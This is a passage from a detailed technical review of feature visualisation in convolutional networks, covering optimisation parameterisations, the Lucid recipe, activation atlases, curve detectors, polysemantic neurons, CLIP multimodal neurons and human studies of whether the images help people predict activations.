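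Blurring the image limits how large a wave in it can grow, while blurring only the gradient slows the growth without limiting it. Suppose that the gradient adds one unit to a wave in each round, and that each blur keeps a share s of the wave. If the program blurs the image, the wave stops growing at s/(1 − s) units, where the blur removes as much as the gradient adds. For the wave that repeats every 4 pixels, with s = 0.29, this limit is 0.41 units, and for the 16-pixel wave it is about 12.5. If the program blurs only the gradient, the 4-pixel wave grows by 0.29 units per round and reaches 290 after a thousand rounds.

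Smoothing the gradient makes fine detail form more slowly, but detail that the gradient consistently favours can still form, whether it is a real edge or persistent noise. Olah and colleagues therefore doubted that smoothing was a regulariser and recognised it as preconditioning, a standard optimisation technique that changes how fast the search moves in each direction without changing the quantity being maximised.

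### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

If transforming the gradient amounts to choosing different coordinates for the image, one can choose good coordinates from the start. *Feature Visualization* proposes decorrelated and whitened coordinates, which vary independently and by equal amounts in typical images. Pixels do neither, since a pixel usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbour.

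The Fourier transform converts an image into the strengths and positions of its waves. This removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels, provided the pattern of correlation is the same everywhere in the image. The waves still differ greatly in strength, which in natural photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency. To correct for this, the Fourier parameterisation stores a number z for each wave and uses z/f as its strength in the image. Average brightness has frequency zero, so it needs a fixed weight instead of 1/f. The ascent changes the values of z, and random values of z give a soft, cloudy image instead of static.

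The weights scale the update to each wave twice. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to a wave's strength in the image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is g/f, so a step of size η changes z by ηg/f. Converting this change back into the image divides it by f again, so the wave's strength changes by ηg/f². For equal values of g, a wave of frequency 16 changes at 1/256 the rate of a wave of frequency 1.

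Adam, the update rule used for the published images, gives a different ratio. It divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient, so every coordinate z moves by about the same amount per round when its gradient is steady. Only the conversion back into the image depends on frequency, so frequency 16 changes at about 1/16 the rate of frequency 1.

| Frequency | Plain ascent on equally weighted waves | Plain ascent, weights 1/f | Adam, weights 1/f |
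|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | about 1/4 |
| 16 | 1 | 1/256 | about 1/16 |
| 64 | 1 | 1/4,096 | about 1/64 |

The table shows how fast each wave changes in the image, relative to frequency 1, when all the gradients are equal. Adam slows fine detail less, but it has an advantage when the gradients are unequal. If strides and pooling made the gradient at frequency 16 ten times as strong, plain ascent would change that wave ten times as fast, whereas Adam would change it at about the same rate as before.

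The three colour channels need similar treatment because red, green and blue usually rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured the correlation between colours in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition to remove it. The decomposition factors the covariance matrix C as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix. The program stores colours as u and converts them to image colours with x = Lu. If g is the gradient with respect to x, a gradient step on u changes x by a multiple of Cg instead of g.

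If there are only two colours, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, a gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Plain ascent now brightens or darkens the picture 19 times as fast as it creates a contrast between the two colours. Garish colours can still appear, but only if the gradient persistently favours them.

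### The same optima by another path

The new coordinates can still represent every image. Every weight is non-zero and L is invertible, so each image corresponds to exactly one set of coordinates and has the same activation in either description. The gradient in the new coordinates is zero exactly where the gradient in pixels is zero, so every activation peak remains a peak of the same height.

Rescaling the coordinates changes the path up to the peaks. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ascent leads to it, and rescaling enlarges some basins and shrinks others. The same random start may then lead to a peak whose image has broad shapes.

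Olah and colleagues could not determine whether the new coordinates led to different, better images or merely reached the same images sooner. Images made by ordinary ascent seemed to keep improving as the number of steps rose exponentially, which suggested that the ascent had not finished. But with all other regularisers switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The researchers also warned that a fair comparison was difficult because each version needs its own settings.

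The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. An ascent that stops before reaching a peak returns whatever has developed by then, and broad shapes develop first. Fine detail would catch up given enough rounds, so the protection is temporary. Later work on deeper networks went further and fixed the strength of every frequency.

### The 2017 recipe

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* combine these coordinates with transformation robustness, which adds scaling and rotation to jitter.

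1. Draw small random values for the Fourier coordinates in decorrelated colours. Starting and working in these coordinates keeps fine noise and garish colours from developing faster than broad shapes.
2. Convert the coordinates into an ordinary image and pad it by 16 pixels on each side. The padding prevents artefacts at the borders.
3. Shift the image at random by up to 16 pixels. This prevents patterns that depend on a fixed position relative to the network's strides and pooling blocks.
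4. Multiply its size by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random. This works against patterns that excite the target at only one exact spacing.
5. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5, which works against patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid.
6. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, so that the resized and rotated image also falls on the grid at varying positions.
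7. Crop the padding, run the result through the network, and read off the target, usually a channel.
8. Follow the gradient back through the network and all the transformations to the Fourier coordinates, and update them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.
9. Repeat from step 2, with new random choices, for 2,560 rounds in all.

Resizing an image slightly disrupts noise much more than objects. Enlarging it by 5 per cent turns a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels into one that repeats every 2.1. About 21 pixels from a point where the two patterns line up, one is dark where the other is light. A dog's head 100 pixels wide becomes 105 pixels wide, and a neuron that detects heads will probably respond to both sizes. Similarly, rotating the image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, which disrupts a fine grid but leaves a head recognisable.

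If a neuron detects a texture at one precise spacing or angle, these transformations also penalise the pattern the researcher wants to see. Olah and colleagues used small transformations and reported that even these seemed very effective.

Regularisers can be ordered by strength. With no regularisation, the search produces adversarial patterns. At the other extreme, it is limited to real images from a dataset, where coincidences can mislead. Frequency penalties and transformation robustness lie between the two. Generative networks trained to produce realistic images are stronger still, but they make it harder to tell what came from the network under study and what from the constraint.

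### How one image hides other preferences

A legible image can still mislead if the neuron responds to several kinds of input. An output for "grocery store", for example, has to recognise both rows of produce and a shop seen from the car park. Gradient ascent usually produces one picture, and Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey that different random starts often end in similar ones. The picture sometimes shows only one kind of input and sometimes mixes several, with different regions developing into different versions of the object. This mixing may explain some of the odd colours in earlier images, where one area may have been turning into a green pepper and another into a red one.

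*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* addresses this by changing the starting image. For a class output, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer.
2. Reduce each set of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the sets differ most.
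3. Lay the images out on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.
4. Divide them into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten blurred averages.

"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" (2016) started each optimisation from an average of 15 images, which worked better than averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200. For a neuron inside the network, it drew those images from the 1,000, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most.

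Visualising the "bell pepper" output produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, both single and in groups. The "movie theater" images showed rows of seats, and façades by day and by night. The colours were more natural and the scenes more coherent than in earlier work. Images for neurons in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, but variety increased from the third layer upwards. Some "grocery store" images looked so much like one kind of produce that the network ranked custard apple or fig first and grocery store second.

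It is harder to judge how much of this variety comes from the neuron, because the averages of real images already supply colours and a rough layout. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that classifiers learn the overall structure of objects and not only distinctive details, contrary to what fooling images had suggested. A coherent layout is weak evidence for this when the starting image contained one. Cases where the optimisation produced something different from the starting image are more informative. Optimising the "ostrich" output from an average of images of wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches. Optimising the "bell pepper" output from an average of images of stuffed peppers produced whole peppers, perhaps because the network had never associated the stuffing with peppers or because whole peppers are much more common.

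In the fully connected hidden layers, the method often failed to separate a neuron's facets. One neuron responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, human faces and trucks, and nearly every starting point produced something like a turtle wearing goggles. The researchers could not tell whether the neuron detected an abstract idea such as "something underwater" or just a round outline. The method also requires someone to choose the number of clusters, and how many facets a neuron has remained unknown.

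### The diversity term

Olah and colleagues produced varied images without clustering real ones. They optimised several images for the same target at once and added a term to the objective that favours differences between them.

Everything depends on how the term measures difference. Comparing pixels would reward an image merely for moving the same object to another place. Olah and colleagues instead borrowed a measure of texture from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image they compute a Gram matrix G, a table with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

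G(i, j) = Σ layer(x, y, i) · layer(x, y, j)

where the sum runs over all positions (x, y). An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, added up over all pairs of images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two matrices are proportional and lower when their patterns differ.

In a layer with two channels and two positions, image A might produce outputs of (2, 0) in the first channel and (0, 1) in the second. Its Gram matrix then has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Image B has the same content with the positions swapped, so its outputs are (0, 2) and (1, 0). Its Gram matrix is identical to A's, so their similarity is 1 and the term does not reward moving the content. Image C produces (1, 0) and (0, 2), which puts 1 and 4 on the diagonal. Its similarity to A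 falls to (4 + 4)/17, or about 0.47, so the term rewards C for containing a different mixture of features.

A single optimised image may not show everything a unit responds to. For one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Real images broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A unit in a higher layer responded to several kinds of ball. Images for another showed cats, foxes and cars, an early example of the mixed-meaning neurons that later work studied.

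The diversity term can also add details unrelated to the target, such as eyes, simply because they make one image less like the others. The images may also vary in unnatural ways. For the unit that detected balls, the term did not cleanly separate footballs and golf balls into different images. Clustering real images gives more natural divisions, but it can only find kinds of input that the collection contains. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two images should be and by what measure, and neither method answers this. It is sensible to treat each new variant as a hypothesis and test it on real images, as Olah and colleagues did with the spoon.

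### Lucid and its successors

Mordvintsev's code for these experiments grew into Lucid, an open-source library that he, Olah and Schubert developed together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid's release with notebooks that ran in a web browser. Readers could reproduce the published images by clicking a button, without installing anything.

Lucid was written for TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine-learning framework, and much of the field later moved to PyTorch. Lucent, an independent PyTorch port, includes Lucid's main functions, among them the Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colours and random transformations of the 2017 recipe. Xplique, a toolkit for explaining neural networks, offers feature visualisation for TensorFlow 2.

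## From single images to accounts of whole convolutional networks, 2017–2021

Tools such as Lucid made it practical to compute an image for every channel of a network, and researchers began to study how the channels work together. Most of this work concerned InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). A unit's label gives its layer and channel, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of layer mixed3b. So many findings come from this one network that small differences between copies matter. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that Lucent's PyTorch version had a slightly different normalisation layer, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

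### From edges to objects

Images from successive layers of InceptionV1 show edges first, then textures, then parts of objects, and finally something close to whole objects. The table combines descriptions from *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019).

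| Layer | What its units respond to |
|---|---|
| First three convolutional layers | Edges at particular angles, then small concentric curves |
| mixed3a and mixed3b | Textures, curves, circles and triangles, with some eyes and very small heads |
| mixed4a | Spirals, boundaries and the first three-dimensional shapes |
| mixed4c | Eyes, leaves, water and other things that many classes share |
| mixed5b | Combinations close to the output classes, such as bowls and cups |

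Part of this progression follows from the architecture. Receptive fields grow with depth, so a unit in an early layer cannot respond to a large object. But the architecture doesn't determine which combinations the network learns. In mixed4c, for example, sand and water appear separately, and both support the class "sandbar". By mixed5b, a single pattern of activity combines them.

The labels also involve some judgement. Unit 4a:406 seemed to detect upward curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. In real images, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

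### Activation atlases

A channel rarely acts alone, so a catalogue with one image per channel gives a limited view of a layer. Carter and colleagues compare it to the alphabet, which contains everything needed to write English but doesn't reveal the words. Their activation atlas instead displays combinations of channels that occur when the network processes real photographs. They build it as follows:

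1. Run a million training images through the network. For each image, pick one position in the chosen layer at random, away from the edges, and record every channel's output there. In a layer with 512 channels, this gives one vector of 512 numbers per image.
2. Lay the vectors out on a plane with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, places similar items close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
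4. Compute an image for each average by activation maximisation, using the transformations of the 2017 recipe.
5. Label each cell with the class it most supports. To estimate this support, multiply each channel's output by the rate at which the class's logit would rise with it, and add up the products.

For the fourth step, let v be the average vector and h the vector that the image being optimised produces at a given position. The usual target would be the dot product h·v, but this can be large simply because h is long. Carter and colleagues therefore maximise

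(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose that v = (1, 0), and that one image produces h = (2, 0) and another (3, 4). The second has the larger dot product, 3 against 2, although most of its activity is in the wrong channel. With n = 1, the scores are 2 and 1.8, so the first image wins.

In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads lie near fur, followed by legs, bare ground, sand and water. Another region contains people, although ImageNet has very few classes for people. Its cells support classes such as "hammer" and "bow tie", which suggests that the network learned to detect people because they often appear with these objects.

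Carter and colleagues also used an atlas to predict mistakes. When they compared the patterns supporting "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark patterns resembled both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the picture as a great white shark. They then tested sets of ten patches chosen in this way on 1,000 training images per class. The patches produced the intended mistake in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best size and corner for each image.

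The experiment is better evidence than a plausible-looking image, because the prediction could easily have failed. But it covers only one network and comparisons the researchers selected, and they say that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably.

An atlas can only include what its sample of photographs contains, and its appearance depends on the grid size and UMAP settings. The average of the vectors in a grid cell may also be far from any vector the network actually produces. Clustering the original vectors would avoid this problem, but Carter and colleagues rejected it because they found the resulting images harder to interpret.

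### The curve detectors

An atlas doesn't explain how a layer computes its patterns from the layer below. The Circuits articles, which Distill began publishing in 2020, addressed this by studying small groups of units together with the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a group a circuit. The circuit they examined most thoroughly produces the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

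Activation maximisation first suggested that these units detect curves. Every image optimised for them contained curves, even with the diversity term, and each unit had its own preferred angle. The images also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers named combing and could not explain. *Zoom In* treats the images as causal evidence, because the optimisation adds whatever makes the unit respond more. But the images show only what makes a unit respond most strongly, and it could also respond weakly to something unrelated.

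To check for this, the team looked at how 3b:379 responded to real images. Many of those that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so the top examples alone might have suggested a clock detector. Cammarata sampled more than 800 images, with equal numbers from each range of activation, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Without seeing their activations, he labelled each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way, or unrelated. Strong activations came reliably from curves, but many weak ones came from images in which he saw no curve.

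Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the researchers multiplied each activation by its frequency. An activation of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 images therefore counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in 100. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45 per cent to noise and to curves that Cammarata had missed. As evidence, they computed images of the mixed3a activity that had driven the unit's response, and these often revealed a faint curve in the photograph. This check isn't fully independent. The units that feed a curve detector are mostly simpler curve and line detectors, so images computed from them may contain curves even if the photograph has none.

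Photographs are also poorly suited to systematic tests, because clear curves are rare and nobody has recorded their angle or radius. The researchers therefore rotated photographs that excited one detector. As its response faded, the neighbouring detector's response grew, so the units were detecting the same shape at different angles. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a detector's response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and lighting made little difference. Sharp corners excited the detectors less than curves did, but the response increased as the researchers rounded the corners.

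The drawings also showed that the units detect curves, but not very reliably, a weakness the optimised images had not revealed. Barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

These tests treat the unit as a black box, but its weights show how it works. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simple curve detector in mixed3a to a full one in mixed3b at the same angle. The large positive weights in this grid form a curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at the places where a longer curve would have them. Simple detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the response. Across the full detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle.

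This reading of the weights slightly simplifies the network, because each grid is the product of two successive convolutions and ignores a ReLU between them. It also leaves out many smaller weights that the researchers did not understand. To test whether these omissions mattered, they set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximated the real ones on drawn curves with a range of radii and angles. A serious gap in the account would probably have made the two sets of units behave differently, at least on drawings.

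Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that an optimised image together with dataset examples is usually strong evidence of what a unit does. The curve detectors support that view, but they are an easy case because a curve is simple to draw and the units are only a few layers from the pixels.

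### Neurons with several meanings

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. These are called polysemantic neurons. One example is unit 4e:55, whose images in *Feature Visualization* contained cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The "grocery store" output is different because its shopfronts and rows of produce belong to one idea.

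The optimised images are evidence against the unit responding only to a feature that cats and cars share, such as the round shape of eyes and headlights. Some contain a coherent cat's head with eyes and whiskers, and others contain shiny metal and the corners of a car. If the unit responded only to a round shape, adding whiskers would not have increased its activation.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, make it unreliable to represent each neuron with one image. If a neuron responds to cats and other things but its image shows only a cat, a researcher will mislabel it. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits harder to study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships.

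*Zoom In* proposes that networks use the same unit for unrelated features so that they need fewer units, an arrangement it calls superposition. In InceptionV1, a unit in layer mixed4c detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixture can't be due to confusion between them.

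A small example shows how it can work. Suppose two units, A and B, have to represent three things. A car activates only A, a dog activates only B, and a boat activates both, always at strength 1. The next layer can recover all three:

- ReLU(A − B) is 1 for a car and 0 for the others.
- ReLU(B − A) is 1 for a dog and 0 for the others.
- ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 for a boat and 0 for the others.

The scheme fails if a car and a dog appear together, because the next layer would then wrongly detect a boat. If they rarely do, the network has stored three features in two units with few errors. Visualising A and B separately would give two images for three features, and neither unit would correspond to only one feature. *Zoom In* therefore treats a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of units that may or may not coincide with a single unit.

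### People and ideas in CLIP

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned pictures from the internet instead of from fixed classes. A vision network converts the picture into a vector, and a language network converts the caption into another. Training makes the two vectors similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied versions whose vision network is a convolutional ResNet.

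Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing, much as some human neurons respond to both Halle Berry's face and her written name. They call these multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to pictures of the word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

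Their most detailed evidence for a person neuron concerns Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him, including photographs, caricatures and political slogans. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence, so it seems to represent a set of associations centred on Trump.

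CLIP's response to writing also affects how it classifies pictures. After noticing that a neuron for waste containers responded to words such as "trash", Goh and colleagues printed "trash" at eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. This changed about 7.6 per cent of the pixels on average and made "waste container" the top class in 95.4 per cent of attempts. Printing "meow" made "Siamese cat" the top class in 46.5 per cent. Like the baseball patch experiment, these experiments tested a prediction that came from studying the network's units.

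Ordinary activation maximisation had trouble with such neurons because a face, a logo and a word don't fit naturally into one picture. Goh and colleagues introduced faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a theme chosen in advance. For the theme of faces, they first trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, to tell faces from other pictures by the activations in an earlier layer. They then maximised

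f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, f computes the neuron's output from them, w contains the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each earlier channel affects the neuron. The second term therefore rewards face-like activity only where it helps excite the neuron.

Suppose three earlier channels detect eyes, letters and noses, and the probe weights them 1, −1 and 1. If the neuron depends equally on eyes and letters but not on noses, the added term favours eyes, discourages letters and ignores noses. Simply adding wᵀg(x) would also have favoured noses, and Goh and colleagues report that this version gave much poorer images.

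With the face theme, images for emotion neurons contained smiles, tears or wide-eyed shock. Other themes included text, logos, architecture, interiors and nature. Since the researcher chooses the theme, a face in the result is weak evidence that the neuron normally responds to faces. The method is more useful for showing what kind of face activates the neuron. The claim that these neurons are multimodal is based mainly on tests with real images and rendered words.

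In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76 per cent interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. The sample is small, and the figures depend on the team's own judgement.

An interpretable neuron can respond to different things at moderate and maximal activation. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common moderate responses seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. An image computed to maximise the neuron would be a poor guide to those moderate responses. Some information also has no obvious neuron. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the team found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that a direction or some more complex structure held the information.

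### Images for living neurons

Activation maximisation also works on recorded biological neurons if an artificial network supplies the gradient, which the brain does not provide. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a deep network as a model of V4, an area of the visual cortex, and computed images to excite chosen recording sites in macaques. The images drove firing beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers also achieved some independent control over whole populations of sites, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect". Cammarata and colleagues mention another team's experiment on a macaque V4 neuron, in which one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines protruding outwards. They consider this weak evidence that combing, which they saw in curve detectors, occurs in brains too.

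## Tests of whether the images explain a neuron, 2020–2023

Finding photographs that excite a neuron is easier than computing an image that does, so researchers needed a reason to prefer the computed image. Their main reason, which Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization*, was that optimisation separates the causes of a neuron's response from things that merely accompany those causes in photographs.

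Suppose a neuron detects dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will mostly show whole faces, so we can't tell from them whether the neuron also needs the rest of the face. In an optimised image, the eyes should appear alone, because adding a snout would not raise the activation.

Olah and colleagues recognised limits to the argument that optimised images show only what causes a neuron to activate. Strong regularisers can bring back features that merely coincide with those causes, and an optimised image shows only an extreme case, whereas a collection of photographs shows what activates a neuron strongly, moderately and hardly at all. Even if an image contains only causes, a person still has to recognise them. In 2020, researchers in Tübingen and their colleagues began to measure whether people could.

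### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

Someone who understands what a channel detects should be able to predict which of two new photographs will activate it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They believed they were the first to measure how well people could predict activations inside a network rather than its final decisions.

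Participants sat in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a screen. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a channel, and the other side showed nine that activated it as little as possible. In some blocks of trials, these reference images were synthetic, made with the 2017 recipe and the diversity term, and in others they were ImageNet photographs. Two more photographs appeared in the middle, and participants had to choose the one that would also strongly activate the channel. They clicked a number from 1 to 3 beside that photograph to record both their choice and their confidence in it, with no time limit. A black frame then marked the chosen photograph and a green frame marked the correct one. Participants with no background in the subject were told only that a computer program had "favourite" and "non-favourite" images.

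Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Participants scored close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing when they saw no reference images, 82 per cent with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

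These percentages include lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share p of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. People therefore learned a good deal about the channels from synthetic images, but more from photographs.

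The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and covered 80 channels. With the same arrangement of reference images, participants scored 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs, a wider gap than in the first experiment. With only one strongly activating image as a reference, the scores fell to 64 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

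Critics had suspected that published images came from unusually clear channels. The first experiment used 45 channels, 36 chosen at random and nine that the researchers picked because their images looked easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine of them, a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

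Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Their average rating was neutral, and a few described the images as exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for how a network behaves on natural images. They add that optimisation's freedom to depart from natural images was supposed to be a strength, since it should show more precisely what a channel detects.

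This reply justifies the choice of task, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the participant understands what causes the activation. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the curve detector 3b:379 showed clocks. If the nine references include clocks and one of the two test photographs shows another clock, a participant can answer correctly while believing that the channel detects clocks. Photographs could therefore lead to more correct answers than synthetic images even if the causal argument for synthetic images were right.

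### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a more direct test of causal understanding. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response can predict what happens when the cause disappears.

Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering part of the scene. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For an imaginary channel that detects eyes, the correct choice would be the copy in which an animal's eyes were still visible, even if the square covered most of its snout.

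The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 250 who passed attention checks, 50 in each of five groups. One group saw synthetic reference images, one saw photographs, and one saw a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images. Another saw photographs blurred except for one patch, to draw attention to the most important feature. The last group saw no reference images. The channels came from nine layers of the network.

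The researchers also calculated how well simple rules would do without any references.

| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Participants without reference images | 60% |
| Participants with synthetic images | 67% |
| Participants with photographs, blurred photographs or the mixture | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
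| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform region | 63% |

All four kinds of reference helped, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. Accuracy with synthetic images was only 7 percentage points higher than with no references, and 4 points higher than that of a rule that ignores the channel. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

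This counts against the causal argument, because knowledge of causes should be most useful for predicting the effect of an intervention. But the test might have missed a real difference between the kinds of reference. Even the blurred photographs, which indicated the important feature, did not raise accuracy above the level of the others, so something else may have limited performance. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover every feature, and the two copies sometimes activated the channel to similar degrees. Accuracy tended to be higher when their activations differed more. The margin of error for synthetic images was also ±4 points, so a small advantage could have gone undetected.

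Performance varied greatly between channels. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, which was easy to see in every kind of reference. For most channels, they did little better than chance, and for one they did clearly worse. Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another relatively little. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so pick out the same information from them more consistently.

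### Larger and newer networks

The first two studies covered only InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units they would have less need for superposition and each unit might have a clearer meaning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They used the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images.

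The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. They included vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Some were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million from ImageNet. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, again through Mechanical Turk.

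Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in every network for which the researchers compared the two. With photographs, accuracy was about 80 per cent for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither more weights nor more training images made the units easier to interpret. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than InceptionV1.

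The results for synthetic images are harder to compare between networks, because researchers had developed the 2017 recipe mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel automatically adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term so that the images activated units to a similar degree in each network, but they kept the rest of the recipe. They also noted that there was no generally accepted way to make such images for vision transformers, and rejected one published method because they found a step in it hard to justify. Lower scores for synthetic images from newer networks may therefore partly reflect an unsuitable recipe. The scores for photographs do not depend on the recipe, so they are better evidence that scale alone did not help.

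Synthetic images from the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes were substantially more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier explanation that noise results from many tiny, coordinated changes, because a network trained this way responds less to them. Photographs were much more helpful than synthetic images even for this network.

All these tests used photographs that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, the strongly activating photograph came from the top 110 of 50,000, and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. Most real images fall between these extremes. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose photographs with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply. The high scores therefore overstate how well people could predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph, whichever kind of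 reference image they had seen.

### Whether synthetic images and photographs activate the same units

People may struggle with synthetic images because the images look strange, or because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then examined an unaltered InceptionV1.

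The test uses the outputs of the last layer because each has a known meaning. An image computed for the "cat" output should excite some of the same units as photographs of cats, such as units that respond to paws or fur. If it raises the "cat" score while mostly exciting other units, it does little to explain how the network recognises real cats.

For each layer, the researchers measured how similar the activations produced by two images were. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both images rank the layer's neurons in the same order from least to most active, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged this measure over three kinds of pair:

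- two photographs of the same class, written here as s(same)
- two photographs of different classes, s(different)
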